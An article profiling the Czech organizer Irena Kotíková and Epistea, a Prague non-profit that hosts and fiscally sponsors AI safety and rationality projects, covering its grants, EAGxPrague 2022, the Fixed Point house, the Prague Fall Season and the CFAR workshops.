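# Irena Kotíková and Epistea: organizing for AI safety and rationality in Prague

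## Irena Kotíková's work in Czech effective altruism

Irena Kotíková is a Czech organizer of conferences, workshops and shared workplaces, many of them for people who work on AI safety. She arranges what researchers need, including a venue, an admissions process, meals and a legal entity that can receive grants, but is not a researcher herself. She formerly chaired the Czech national association for effective altruism, and since 2022 she has led the relaunch of Epistea, a Prague non-profit that runs and houses projects on AI safety and clear thinking.

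Organizing matters more in AI safety than it would in an older science. In its strategy for 2018, the Czech Association for Effective Altruism (CZEA) noted that most beginners in the field had to learn the basics alone, without textbooks or teachers, so it planned a summer school. Events like this need someone to find a building and feed the students, and in Prague that has often been Kotíková or people working with her.

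### Effective altruism and rationality in Prague

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. According to *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own introduction, some charities help 100 or even 1,000 times as many people as others do with the same resources. The choice of problem therefore matters a great deal to people in the movement, and many chose to work on risks that could end or permanently cripple humanity. CZEA's 2018 strategy gave the usual argument for working on AI, which is that the problem gets little attention relative to its stakes and that general AI could change the future of mankind more than nuclear energy did.

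The rationality community overlaps with EA, but its focus is on studying and practising better reasoning and decision-making. Many of its members read the forum LessWrong. Members of Prague's LessWrong group founded CZEA in the second half of 2016, with help from people in Oxford and at Harvard. From 2016 the two communities met and worked in a shared space in the Dharmasala teahouse. In autumn 2025 Effective Altruism Prague announced a reading group on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on extinction risk from AI, with its last session in the same teahouse.

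By the summer of 2022, Kotíková and her fellow organizers counted about 20 people in Prague working full-time in or with related organizations, and about a hundred in the two communities more broadly. They thought this made Prague probably at least equal to any other city in continental Europe. A reader from Berlin replied that a quick count there found more than 30 full-time workers, so Prague was one of the larger centres but probably not the largest.

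The Czech Association for Effective Altruism made an economic case for working in Prague. EA began in rich countries, where one standard piece of advice was to "earn to give", meaning to take a highly paid job and donate much of the salary. Czech salaries were too low for this to be a good plan, but they also made skilled work cheap. A very good PhD in mathematics or computer science might earn as little as 800 euros a month. A conference with European reach cost much less in Prague than in Berlin or London, and much of Germany was four or five hours away by road. The association concluded that Prague should contribute research and services to the global movement and leave most of the fundraising to others. This plan suited Kotíková, whose skill was running events.

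### Her path to CZEA

Kotíková writes as IrenaK on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. In her profile, she describes herself as a former chairperson of the Czech association and an experienced career coach who starts projects she finds "exciting and fun". In a late 2022 comment, she wrote that she had been running events for more than ten years.

According to a listener's notes on her talk at a Berlin conference, Kotíková (2023), in *A New Model for Global Community Building*, she had spent over 20 years building communities in various fields, only the last five of them in EA and rationality. That would place her arrival around 2018. Public sources do not record what she organized before then, where she studied, what her first jobs were, or when she chaired CZEA. CZEA's second chairman, Jan Kleňha, left for another organization in October 2017, so her term probably began after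 that. It was over by the time she described herself as running the Prague Fall Season, a programme that began in autumn 2022.

The association she joined was small and had just begun to turn professional. It had grown from three founders to 15 members while organizing its first conference in 2016, and by 2018 it had a foreign grant to hire a full-time coordinator. Its members were eager to hire one because they had noticed that one person working full-time gets more done than ten people who each give a tenth of their time and spend much of it coordinating.

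About the end of 2020, Irena, Kristina and colleagues, in *CZEA Strategy and Ultimate Report*, appealed to the forum's readers for donations. The five signatories used first names and no titles, but the Irena at the head of the list is almost certainly Kotíková. The projects they listed lean heavily towards AI safety:

- the Human-Aligned AI Summer School, which teaches AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend) to researchers and students
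- AI Safety Camp and the AI Safety Research Program
- Effective Thesis, which steers students towards thesis topics that could do a lot of good
- European workshops and an alumni reunion for the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a US organization that teaches reasoning techniques

They also said CZEA would use the money to pay people developing new projects until those projects could apply to funders under their own names. New projects often cannot win grants because they have nothing to show yet. Czech salaries were low, so a modest donation paid for a lot of someone's time.

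According to the record, Kotíková helped to lead, and for a time chaired, the Czech Association for Effective Altruism, which specialized in getting such projects started, but she should not be credited personally with everything on that list. Effective Thesis and the first CFAR workshops date from 2017, before she joined the movement by her own account. The association's group page on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, lists Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, as the organizer.

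### The Covid response

Kulveit is also the main source for Kotíková's role in the Czech government's response to Covid, the least documented part of her career. In late 2022, as chairman of the European Summer Program on Rationality, a Czech non-profit that runs camps for talented teenagers, he wrote that the two of them had been fairly involved in the response. He judged that their efforts had been at least partly successful and had likely helped prevent thousands of deaths and some economic damage. He also said the work had made them both unpopular with opponents of vaccines and lockdowns.

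Kulveit said in the same comment that he is Kotíková's friend and has worked with her on many projects, and he was assessing his own work as well as hers. There is independent evidence for his part in the Czech Ministry of Health's *Odpověď Ministerstva zdravotnictví na žádost o informace dle zákona č.106/1999 Sb* (2020), a reply to a freedom-of-information request about PES, the index of epidemic risk that the government linked to alert levels and matching restrictions. The ministry named 13 experts who had worked on the index, including Kulveit, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Tomáš Gavenčiak, his colleague on EpidemicForecasting.org, but not Kotíková.

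Her absence from the list does not prove much, because the list covers a single tool and the people on it are mostly academics and data analysts. Someone who coordinated the advisers or handled their operations would be unlikely to appear there. But her absence does leave Kulveit's word as the only evidence for her role, whatever it was.

The figure of thousands of deaths is harder to accept as it stands. Advice saves lives only if somebody acts on it, and at the end of 2020 Kulveit complained publicly that the government had not. CNN Prima News' *Vláda se podle poradce neřídila systémem PES* (roughly, "The government did not follow the PES system, says adviser") reported his fear that Czech strategy rested on the mistaken idea that the country could compromise with the virus, accepting several thousand deaths to spare the economy. He expected this only to postpone the problem. His later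 claim can still be true, since he and Kotíková may have had more influence at other times or through other channels. But it is one participant's estimate, with no published calculation, and there is no way to separate her share from his.

### Translating effective altruism

Language was a more ordinary problem for a Czech association, and Kotíková has set out her own views on it. CZEA's 2018 strategy called for a better Czech website and for translations of key books such as *Doing Good Better*, an introduction to EA by the philosopher William MacAskill. The Czech texts were meant only to interest visitors enough to go on to the detailed sources in English.

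Writing as IrenaK, she gives four reasons against the view that a translation adds nothing. She says she has often encountered this view, which holds that the movement mainly wants people who already speak English and that they would read the original anyway.

1. Some very talented people, who could contribute a great deal, do not communicate well in English. A movement that recruits only in English will probably miss them.
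2. People who seem competent in English may still be less willing to read it. If they understand less than all of a text, they may enjoy it less.
3. A text in one's first language seems to "land" differently, above all where the writer wants an emotional connection. Readers appear to take the message in more deeply.
4. Much EA material already addresses the English-speaking world, and a reader in a small foreign city can conclude that the whole thing is meant for other people.

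The first of these is the only one in which she denies that everyone worth reaching speaks English. In the other three, she accepts all or most of that premise but rejects the inference. People who can read the original may still not read it, or may read it and stay unmoved. This seems the better argument, because her opponents can always reply that gifted people who don't speak English are rare, whereas hesitant readers of a second language are extremely common.

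She presents all this as her experience, hedges it with "seems", and says that a full answer could fill its own post. A sceptic would object that she does not weigh the benefit of translating against the cost, since a small association that pays for a translated book cannot spend the same money on a workshop. Her case also depends on the purpose. The third and fourth reasons matter a lot for a public introduction to EA, but much less for technical work on AI alignment, where anyone who stays in the field will have to read and write English anyway.

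### EAGxPrague 2022

This topic had its own track at EAGxPrague 2022, the largest event of Kotíková's years at CZEA for which she has published figures. EAGx conferences are the community-run version of EA Global, the effective altruism movement's main conference series. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs EA Global, provides funding and support such as the event app, while local organizers choose the programme, decide whom to admit and run the event. The Prague conference took place on 13–15 May 2022, with the two full days at Charles University's Faculty of Arts in the Old Town, according to the Czech Association for Effective Altruism's *EAGxPrague 2022* (2022).

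The association expected more than 500 people this time, up from 122 at the first EAGxPrague in 2016. The forum announcement, *Apply for EAGxPrague by April 30th*, described it as the first in-person EA conference in a non-English-speaking country for over three years. The programme reflected local interests, with sessions on taking EA into other cultures, the lessons of Covid, and epistemics, meaning how people and groups form beliefs and how accurate those beliefs are. On AI alignment, the organizers promised recent results on large models and "more confusing questions" about what it means to align AI with humanity.

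Kotíková later discussed the numbers on the forum with other organizers, some of them annoyed by people who accept a place and never appear. As IrenaK she agreed that good manners make an organizer's life easier, but pointed out that some people always drop out and that one can plan for it. Her team had assumed that about 10% of registered people would stay away. As she remembered it, about 450 registered and about 410 came, which is a no-show rate of roughly 9%. A caterer working from the 10% rule would have prepared for 405 guests and been wrong by five. (The 450 excludes people who cancelled properly, because the system no longer counted them as registered. The full loss between signing up and turning up was therefore larger.)

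The step before that, registration, gave her more trouble. Accepted applicants still had to register, and quite close to the deadline up to 150 of them had not, for a conference with room for roughly 500. Some did not intend to come, since people could apply to several conferences at once, and others were procrastinating. She could not tell which were which. If she gave their places to other applicants, the venue would overflow if all 150 then registered on the last day, but if she held the places and nobody came, she would have turned people away while seats stayed empty.

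Kotíková wrote that the conference cost roughly £270 per person, including £120 for food, so having 150 undecided guests left about £18,000 in food spending uncertain. At that rate, the whole event would have cost about £108,000 for the roughly 400 people present. Because the venue had no caterer, her team could choose what food to buy and how much, and she noted that they could easily have served just lunch and snacks.

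That freedom probably explains part of the low price. In general notes on its conference page, the Czech Association for Effective Altruism (CZEA) puts the cost of events in the series at between $500 and $2,000 per person, with EAGx events towards the bottom of the range. It attributes the cost to venues' heavy markups on catering and audio-visual services. At the exchange rate of May 2022, £270 was about $330. The comparison is loose because Kotíková did not break down the remaining £150, which may or may not include staff pay and travel grants. Still, it fits what CZEA argued in 2018 about the cost of holding events in Prague.

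Attendees do not normally cover such sums. When the conference returned in May 2025, entry was free and the suggested standard donation was £70 (Hana, Radek and colleagues, 2025, *Apply now for EAGxPrague2025*), about a quarter of the cost per guest three years earlier.

The organizers of the 2022 conference enjoyed the weekend and thought it a shame that everyone was in town so briefly. By the end of May, they had decided to invite people back for twelve weeks in the autumn, so they needed a building and an organization to run it by September.

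## Epistea and its support for AI safety projects

Kotíková found an existing organization for her autumn plans, Epistea, which was then about three years old. Jan Kulveit and a small group of collaborators had started it in 2019 to research and teach rationality and epistemics. That summer they ran a workshop on group rationality, the Epistea Summer Experiment, and they planned three more workshops around Europe for 2020. The first, which nora announced on the EA Forum, was to take place near Oxford in May, last three and a half days, cost £400 and help participants form beliefs more carefully. The pandemic stopped the plan, and most of the original staff moved on to other projects.

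In 2022, Kotíková had projects but needed an organization to receive money for them. According to Epistea's *Announcing a new organization*, posted on the forum in about May 2023, she was looking for a fiscal sponsor, and she and Kulveit decided to rebuild Epistea as an umbrella organization under her leadership. She is therefore the founder of Epistea in its current form, but not of the original group, which began in 2019.

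Epistea seems to have kept its old legal entity, a registered association (*zapsaný spolek*) called Epistea z.s. In the first half of 2022, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022), which advises the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn on grants, announced $425,000 for the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS), with Epistea z.s. as the receiving charity. ACS is Kulveit's research group, and Kotíková's team only settled on its autumn programme at the end of May. The application for this money probably predates her leadership, so she shouldn't get the credit for it.

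### How fiscal sponsorship works

The ACS grant is a good example of fiscal sponsorship, in which a registered organization receives and manages money for a project that has no legal entity of its own. It goes roughly like this:

1. A project applies to a funder and names a sponsor as the charity that will receive the money.
2. The funder pays the sponsor and specifies the purpose. Here the purpose was general support of ACS, so Epistea could not spend the grant on, say, a conference of its own.
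3. The sponsor holds the money, pays the project's salaries and bills out of it, and keeps the accounts.
4. The sponsor charges an overhead fee for this work, usually a percentage of the grant.

The project's leaders decide what research to do or which students to admit, but the sponsor is responsible for the money. The Trust for Conservation Innovation (2014), an American sponsor, explains that the sponsor's board oversees the funds while its staff manage contributions and support operations, which lets project leaders keep costs low and concentrate on their programme. *Fiscal Sponsorship* (2020), a guide from New York Lawyers for the Public Interest, says that donors in the United States may request that a gift go to a particular project but may not direct it. Otherwise the sponsor would only be passing money to a group without charitable status. Czech associations work under different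 law, but a sponsor in any country has to be willing to refuse improper payments, and its projects have to trust it to approve legitimate ones.

Epistea did not state its fee in the announcement. A 5% fee, for example, would have earned it $21,250 from the 2022 ACS grant.

### What Epistea offered in 2023

Besides sponsorship, Epistea offered to book travel and accommodation, process applications and reimbursements, help with visas, and organize conferences, retreats and workshops. It supported projects worldwide but considered itself a particularly good fit for those in the EU. It also ran its own projects, which at that time were the Fixed Point house, the Prague Fall Season and a residency programme.

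Kotíková led four full-time staff and four contractors. Jana Meixnerová was head of programmes, Viktorie Havlíčková was head of operations and Martin Hrádela managed the house. The others were an operations associate, a user experience specialist, an interior designer and two people on special projects. None of them had a research title. This fits a service organization, but it means Epistea's effect on AI safety depends almost entirely on what other people do with its help.

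Epistea said it had no institutional funding and relied on money for particular projects and overhead fees from projects it sponsored. It called this "not ideal" and asked for a long-term funder.

Fees are an unstable source of income for Epistea because they rise and fall with other groups' grants, while its own rent and salaries do not. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced $243,500 for ACS in 2023 and $64,000 in 2024. At the same hypothetical 5%, Epistea's income from those grants would have dropped from about $12,200 to $3,200, though the amount of bookkeeping ACS needed probably didn't fall as much.

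The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) listed $229,000 for general support of Epistea itself in its announcement for the second half of 2023. The money came through Lightspeed Grants, a parallel programme whose largest funder was Tallinn. Epistea had asked for general support because an organization can spend it on whatever it needs, including staff whose salaries no single project covers. But the fund's lists for 2024 and 2025 contain no similar grant to Epistea.

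### The money for AI safety

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) continue the series. The table lists the amounts the fund recommended in these four rounds with Epistea as the receiving charity. The fund warns that a few recommendations may change or fall through before payment.

| For | 2022 (first half) | 2023 (second half) | 2024 | 2025 |
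|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS | $425,000 | $243,500 | $64,000 | $706,000 |
| PIBBSS | – | $186,000 | – | – |
| AI Futures Project | – | – | $505,000 | – |
| Sentinel | – | – | $131,000 | – |
| Simplex | – | – | $74,000 | – |
| Live Theory | – | – | – | $128,000 |
| Amplifying AI Safety | – | – | – | $30,000 |
| Epistea itself | – | $229,000 | – | – |

This comes to about $2.7 million, of which only the $229,000 in the bottom row, or about 8%, was for Epistea to spend as it liked. The rest is the projects' money, less whatever fee they had agreed. (The FTX grant for the Hostačov chateau went to a different non-profit, ESPR, and has no place in this total.)

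A smaller figure of $58,000 also circulates for ACS in 2023, but it leaves out $185,500 that Lightspeed Grants paid as a first instalment. Of the 2025 figure for ACS, $400,000 is unconditional and $306,000 is a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only if ACS raises money from other donors. Live Theory's grant likewise includes $70,000 in matching. Applicants had a reason to take this risk, because the fund gave those who accepted such terms a boost in its evaluation.

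ACS accounts for just over half of the total. Kulveit leads it at the Center for Theoretical Study in Prague, according to the staff page of PAIR, a camp he has directed. His research draws on active inference, a neuroscience theory in which an agent acts to keep what it observes close to what it predicts. He also works on hierarchical agency, the study of agents that consist of smaller agents, as a company consists of its employees. This matters for alignment because it isn't obvious what it means to align an AI system with a society, or with a company whose employees want different things.

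PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) brings people from other fields into AI safety. Its *What can we learn from biological and social systems* invited researchers who study complex behaviour in nature and society to spend a summer on a project connecting their own subject with AI safety, mentored by an experienced alignment researcher. PIBBSS later reported that the 2022 fellowship lasted 12 weeks and had 20 fellows and 14 mentors. About five of the fellows came from philosophy, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, four from physics and complex systems, and the rest from biology, economics, chemistry and computational social science.

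The projects that joined in 2024 had weaker ties to Prague. The AI Futures Project forecasts how advanced AI might develop and is best known for its scenario *AI 2027*. Sentinel's forecasters watch for emerging global catastrophes, and Simplex studies how neural networks represent the world internally. Two small projects, Live Theory and Amplifying AI Safety, joined in 2025. The fund lists them for general support without describing their work.

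By 2025 PIBBSS and the AI Futures Project had their own charities to receive grants. The fund recommended about $1 million for PIBBSS, nearly all of it as a matching pledge, and about $2 million for the AI Futures Project. Together, this was more than three times what it recommended through Epistea that year. This is a success for the field, since sponsors exist partly so that young projects can outgrow them, but a sponsor that relies on fees loses clients just as they start to bring in substantial money.

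### The summer school and the ILIAD conference

Epistea supports the Human-Aligned AI Summer School (HAAISS), which was already among CZEA's projects in 2020. The four-day school focuses more on ways of approaching alignment than on the latest results, and participants must already understand current machine learning. The fourth school took place in Prague in July 2024, according to its announced dates, and the fifth followed on 22–25 July 2025. Speakers for the fifth included Kulveit, Noah Siegel of Google DeepMind and, by remote link, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic.

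In late June 2025, a month before it started, the 2025 Human-Aligned AI Summer School still had room for more participants and some extra money to support them. The organizers particularly wanted people with strong technical backgrounds who were new to alignment. Finding suitable students seems to have been at least as hard that year as finding funds. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker within effective altruism, reportedly gave the school $160,000 in 2024 and $115,000 in 2025.

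In July 2025 Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, listed a $200,000 grant to Epistea titled "AI Safety Conference". The grant reportedly grew to $326,630 later, and the conference was reportedly ODYSSEY, the second in a series called ILIAD. ILIAD describes ODYSSEY as a five-day meeting of more than 100 researchers to build scientific foundations for AI alignment. Two of the confirmed attendees, Paul Riechers and Adam Shai, work at Simplex, which had received its 2024 grant through Epistea.

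### What the grants are evidence of

A large grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund is not proof that a project works. Each of the fund's recommenders estimates how much good each applicant would do with more money, and an algorithm then takes turns distributing funds according to those estimates. The fund notes that this tends to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everybody finds reasonable.

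Of the $706,000 recommended for ACS in 2025, $689,000 came from the "Freedom Track", a panel of three people. The six recommenders on the main panel contributed $17,000, and a simulated recommender that averages everyone's views contributed nothing. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz was one of the three Freedom Track recommenders. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) wrote that he had put in well over the required hours in both 2024 and 2025 and still could not seriously investigate all the promising applications. The largest grant in the table therefore shows that between one and three well-informed people thought highly of ACS, which is worth something, but they did not evaluate its results in any depth.

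### From clear thinking to AI risk

Epistea explains its work by saying that it wants to help with "clear thinking and scale-sensitive caring" (caring more when more people are at stake), and that it believes action in areas such as existential risk often follows from good epistemics. The announcement is in Epistea's name and refers to Kotíková in the third person, so she may explain the work differently.

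Applied to AI, the argument would be that the danger of the transition to powerful AI depends partly on decisions by companies, governments and researchers. They decide in groups, under great uncertainty, and often with no chance to try again. A group can easily miss a danger that several members have noticed if each assumes the others know better. Anyone who helps such groups reason well would therefore reduce the risk a little, even without knowing in advance which decision will matter.

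I̶t is the last step that seems weakest.

An executive can know that a system is dangerous and still release it because a competitor is about to release a similar one. The problem then is incentives or law, and better reasoning would only help the executive see it more clearly. Clear thinking also makes people better at whatever they already do, which may be building more powerful AI. Epistea's phrase about caring is a partial answer, since the organization wants people to have good values as well as good beliefs, but values are likely harder to teach in a workshop than probability.

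A workshop with more qualified applicants than places could test at least some of this by admitting people by lottery and comparing the two groups a year or two later. Forecasting questions with known answers would show whether the participants had become better at judging probabilities. To find out whether the workshop changed how participants acted, researchers would have to check whether they dropped failing projects sooner or changed their plans when the evidence changed, and ask judges who did not know who had attended to rate both groups' later work on AI safety.

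To test groups, researchers could split the evidence about a past decision among a team's members and see whether trained teams combine it and choose better than untrained ones. If training improved forecasts but not decisions, Epistea's argument would fail, because it depends on training leading to better decisions.

There is no such public comparison for Epistea's events. A participant in an earlier workshop recommended the 2020 one in a comment on the forum and called the team "brilliant", but this is a judgement of the teachers, and people can enjoy a workshop without acting differently afterwards.

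The case for fiscal sponsorship doesn't depend on the argument from epistemics. If ACS does useful research, then keeping its accounts is useful too, though how useful depends on whether someone else would have kept them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's lists include several other sponsors, such as Ashgro, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Players Philanthropy Fund, so many of these projects could probably have found another sponsor. Epistea's advantage is likely greatest for groups working in Europe, especially those in Prague that also need an office or someone to run their events.

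### Epistea in 2026

Public sources from 2026 do not name Epistea's director. Kotíková led the organization in 2023 and there is no sign of a successor, so she probably still leads it. In an undated profile on the forum, Epistea describes itself as an umbrella organization for work on existential security and epistemics, and lists Fixed Point and the Prague Fall Season as the projects it operates. The 2025 grants show that it was still sponsoring projects that year, and ACS was by far its largest client on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list.

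The Human-Aligned AI Summer School (2026) announced its sixth meeting for 13–16 July in Prague. The organizers planned to check each of the classical arguments for AI risk against a decade of evidence. They also planned sessions on how companies train their models today and on how to align systems made up of many people and AIs, which is the subject ACS studies. They expected most places to fill by mid-June. The school probably went ahead, but no public account confirms this.

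The next grants are also uncertain. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to announce its 2026 recommendations in the autumn, with an estimated $20–40 million to distribute. Epistea's fee income for the following year will depend partly on how its projects do.

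## The Prague Fall Season, the Fixed Point house and the CFAR workshops

The Prague Fall Season was Kotíková's main project when she was looking for a fiscal sponsor. For about three months in the autumn of 2022, people from effective altruism and the rationality community could live and work near one another in Prague without moving there permanently. Epistea provided a house called Fixed Point for them to work in, and Kotíková co-led a series of CFAR workshops during the same months.

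### How a season works

The project's website, Prague Fall Season (2022), explained the idea by comparing it with large EA conferences. When one takes place in London or San Francisco, many people are in town at once, and some stay on to meet or start something together. But most leave within days, because nobody has told them it would be worth staying and they have nowhere to work. A season extends those few days to about 12 weeks and adds desks and a programme of events.

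The season also solves a coordination problem. Someone willing to spend the autumn abroad has little reason to pick Prague unless other people pick it too. The organizers called the autumn's events a "Schelling point", a game theory term for a choice that people converge on without consulting each other, because each expects the others to make it. They hoped people would gather in other cities at other times of year, perhaps in the San Francisco Bay Area in winter, so that frequent travellers could make fewer, longer trips.

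The organizers credited the original idea to Elizabeth Garrett, one of their advisers, who applied it to a person's life as well as to a community. Kotíková used both versions in her 2023 Berlin talk. A person might give one season to a career and the next to health or friends, since nobody can do everything well at once. An ordinary local group runs all year and grows slowly, and newcomers learn its customs from longtime members. A community season brings together people who have mostly never met and will soon leave, so it lacks that shared culture.

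### The case for Prague

The organizers argued that Prague is cheap, so people can live longer on the same savings and afford to try things that may fail. EU citizens can work there freely. The organizers wrote that citizens of many other countries could come and work independently for three months without a visa, and that people from Eastern Europe or Asia often found a Czech visa easier to get than a British or American one. A reader asked which visas and countries they meant. The question was sensible because permission to enter a country does not always include permission to work there.

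The organizers said Prague felt "more sane" and more grounded to them, but they told readers who wanted to upend their lives that the Bay Area would probably suit them better. They said Prague was for people who found the competition for attention and contacts in the larger hubs a distraction from useful work. They also mentioned Einstein, who moved back to Zurich after 16 months in Prague but later said he had found the concentration he needed for general relativity at the city's German university.

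### The first season in numbers

The organizers had aimed for an average of 30 to 60 extra people on longer stays, plus a few hundred short visits. Afterwards, Epistea (2023) counted 25 long-term residents and over 300 international visitors between September and December. In a separate post about the house, Epistea reported that 350 people had visited it.

The notes on Kotíková's talk have slightly different figures: 27 residents who stayed 9.2 weeks on average, about 150 other visitors whom the team tracked, more than 70 events, and about 357 people on the season's Slack chat. The figure of 350 for the house may be a count of Slack accounts, since the two numbers are so close. The "over 300" may include the CFAR workshops, which had 137 participants and 19 staff and instructors. Those 156 people and the 150 visitors add up to 306. If Epistea counted this way, some of the 300 spent most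 of their stay in a village outside Prague.

The 27 residents stayed an average of 9.2 weeks, or about 248 weeks in total, which is equivalent to roughly 21 residents at any one time over a 12-week season. To reach even the bottom of the target range, the house would have needed at least nine more people from among its longer-staying visitors. It may have had them, since 55 to 60 people were using the house at its busiest.

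This is a respectable turnout for a project that went from decision to opening in about four months, but these figures measure only attendance. The residents worked on subjects from AI safety and forecasting to animal welfare and pandemic preparedness. Some had a definite project and others were still looking for one. There is no public record of what came of their stay.

Kotíková acknowledged that her team had started a programme, an organization and a building at the same time, and that one of the three was always neglected. They underestimated dull tasks such as invoices and reimbursements. Residents wanted clearer guidance on what the programme expected of them. She also found it hard to keep the place intellectually stimulating, because providing good desks wasn't enough to get people talking about interesting things. She still defended the decision to start quickly, since the alternative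 was to wait a year and a half for a more polished launch.

### Do hubs take people from one another?

When the organizers announced the first season, one reader on the EA Forum agreed that putting talented people close together is useful, but worried that money would be wasted if donors paid every hub to attract people and the hubs drew them from each other, much as American states outbid one another for companies. The reader had recently heard of hub projects in Boston, Cape Town, the Bahamas and Berlin, but guessed that a smaller hub would mostly draw people from nearby or people who had no hub at all, and suggested giving them priority for residencies.

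Someone familiar with the Prague community replied that nobody was founding a new hub. Prague had had a coworking space since about 2017, and about 15 people there already worked full-time on relevant projects. The community's members had concentrated on the work and neglected to write forum posts about themselves. The commenter added that a movement with one giant hub is fragile. For example, if one side in the American culture wars turned on effective altruism, a movement based mostly in the United States would suffer both from the hostility and from its members' opinions polarizing in response.

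The first half of this reply doesn't really answer the objection, because a community can be years old and still spend new money on drawing people away from London. The second half does, because it gives a reason to want some people in Prague even if they would otherwise have been in London.

A rough sum shows how much depends on where the residents come from. Suppose 30 people leave a hub of 300 to join a Prague community of 100. The number of possible pairs of people in Prague rises by 3,435, but the larger hub loses 8,535. By this measure, the move is a clear loss. If the same 30 people had no hub before, there is only the gain. (The sum overstates the loss, because nobody gets to know everyone in a community of 300, whereas people who eat lunch in the same house for two months probably do meet.)

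One applicant's comment supports the more favourable case. The applicant led a small group far from any hub and wanted to spend some time among people with the same interests without moving permanently. But there is no public breakdown of where the residents came from, so the objection remains open.

Berlin seems to have had more full-time workers than Prague, but the season didn't depend on Prague being the continent's largest hub. A smaller community may even gain more from 30 visitors.

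### Fixed Point

The Dharmasala teahouse was too small for a season, so the team opened Fixed Point at Koperníkova 6 in Vinohrady, a historic part of the city next to Grébovka park. Epistea's *Announcing the Prague community space* (2023) lists up to 50 desks across five floors, a common room for up to 60 people, two large kitchens, a small gym, a nap room and a garden. According to the Fixed Point guest house manual, visitors could also stay on site for up to three weeks, in four bedrooms with ten beds in total.

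The name Fixed Point is a mathematical joke. A fixed point of a function is an input that the function leaves unchanged, so f(x) = x. Theorems about fixed points appear in almost every field the house's users work in. In game theory, for instance, the proof that every finite game has an equilibrium uses one.

A participant in the 2022 season who later worked from other offices as a travelling researcher called Fixed Point by far the best of them, and praised the park for walking conversations and the nearby cheesecake. People who disliked the house had less reason to comment, but this participant could compare it with other offices.

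Funding the house was harder. Subsidies had covered it at first, but in May 2023 Epistea was moving to paid memberships at €880 a month. Each member got their own desk, 24-hour access, lunch, snacks and the use of meeting rooms. Renting all 50 desks at full price would have brought in €44,000 a month, or €528,000 a year.

It probably brought in much less. Epistea offered discounts to people on lower incomes, and financial aid to students and to visitors who came only a few days a month. With 30 members, ten of them paying half price, income would have been €22,000, half the maximum. Epistea said it had based the fee on the monthly cost of running the house but did not say how many paying members it had assumed, so it is unclear how close €22,000 would have come to covering that cost.

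The full price was also high for Prague, more than some very good Czech PhDs had earned in a month in 2018. Wages had risen by 2023, but a membership still made most sense for someone whose employer had a foreign grant. Epistea offered to invoice employers directly and was also looking for a long-term funder. Later that year, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $229,000 for Epistea, about as much as five months of membership fees at full occupancy.

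It is unclear whether Fixed Point still operates, and Epistea's undated forum profile doesn't resolve the question. Readers of Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with rationalists, held their Prague meetup at Fixed Point in autumn 2023, according to *Prague, Czech Republic ACX Meetups Everywhere Fall 2023* (2023). By April 2026 they were back at the teahouse, as *Prague, Czech Republic ACX Spring Schelling 2026* (2026) shows, and Effective Altruism Prague had used the teahouse for its reading group in autumn 2025. This is weak evidence that Fixed Point has closed, since groups choose venues for many reasons, but a house with a common room for 60 would be an obvious place for such meetings.

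### The Epistea Residency

Epistea planned the second season for 1 September to 10 December 2023 and narrowed its subject to existential security, epistemics and rationality. It expected visitors to pay at least part of the cost of the house. The residency at the centre of the programme changed the most.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Up to three months | Ten weeks |
| Participants | Individuals, with or without a project | Teams of three to five |
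| Subject | Open | Rationality, epistemics and "civilizational sanity" |
| Expected result | None stated in advance | A finished output or a major milestone |
| Living costs | Stipend, travel and accommodation | Support only if Epistea found the money |

The new format addresses the 2022 residents' complaint that they hadn't known what they were expected to do. A team that has to run a workshop or finish a paper by 25 November needs less guidance, and outsiders can check whether it did so.

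Epistea's *New wind in rationality's sails* (2023) gives the reason for the narrower subject. Research on new methods in rationality had slowed down a great deal, partly because the people who used to do it had turned to working on AI risk directly. Epistea thought this was a mistake, for the reasons it gives for its work in general, and wanted to bring new people into the field. It suggested projects such as these:

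- a way for groups to avoid acting together on a belief that is false but that everyone expects the others to hold
- an AI tool to help with Double Crux, a technique in which two people who disagree look for a belief that would change both their minds if it turned out to be wrong
- simple, easily spread explanations of the transition to advanced AI for the general public
- tools to help people avoid turning into "ideological bots"

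The tentative mentors included Kulveit, Anna Salamon and Nora Ammann. The minimum commitment was 20 hours a week, so that residents could keep a part-time job. Over ten weeks, this comes to 200 hours each, or 800 for a team of four. A team could design and test a workshop in that time, or write a good series of explanatory posts. The time was short for the most ambitious suggestion on the list, which was to rethink applied rationality from scratch.

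Funding was scarcer than in the first year. CFAR had made a preliminary commitment to fund part of the residency, and teams would have to apply to it separately. Shortly before the start, Prague Fall Season (2023) expected 30 residents and invited short-term visitors, but had no funds to support the visitors. A well-paid programmer or someone on a grant can afford an unpaid autumn in Prague, but a student often can't. Yet one of the season's original aims had been to be more accessible than the hubs in Britain and America.

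There is no public account of what the 2023 teams produced. Team members may have published some of their work under their own names without mentioning the residency. But Epistea had asked for concrete outputs, and listing them would have been the easiest way to show that the format worked. There is also no sign of a season after 2023.

### The CFAR workshops

The largest events of the 2022 season were the four CFAR workshops, CFAR's first in nearly three years. John Steidley announced them on 20 July 2022, according to the forum's page on the *Center for Applied Rationality*, and ran them with Kotíková. Each lasted four and a half days in a village about 90 minutes from Prague, and attendance was free.

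CFAR warned applicants that the workshops were experimental. Earlier workshops had started from participants' problems, which the instructors called "bugs", while the new ones would start by asking what participants wanted and how they could get it. Some of the techniques came from academic psychology and others from outside practices such as Focusing. In Focusing, developed by the philosopher Eugene Gendlin, a person attends closely to a vague bodily feeling until they can put it into words. People who do this for several days, far from home, may tell near-strangers a lot about themselves.

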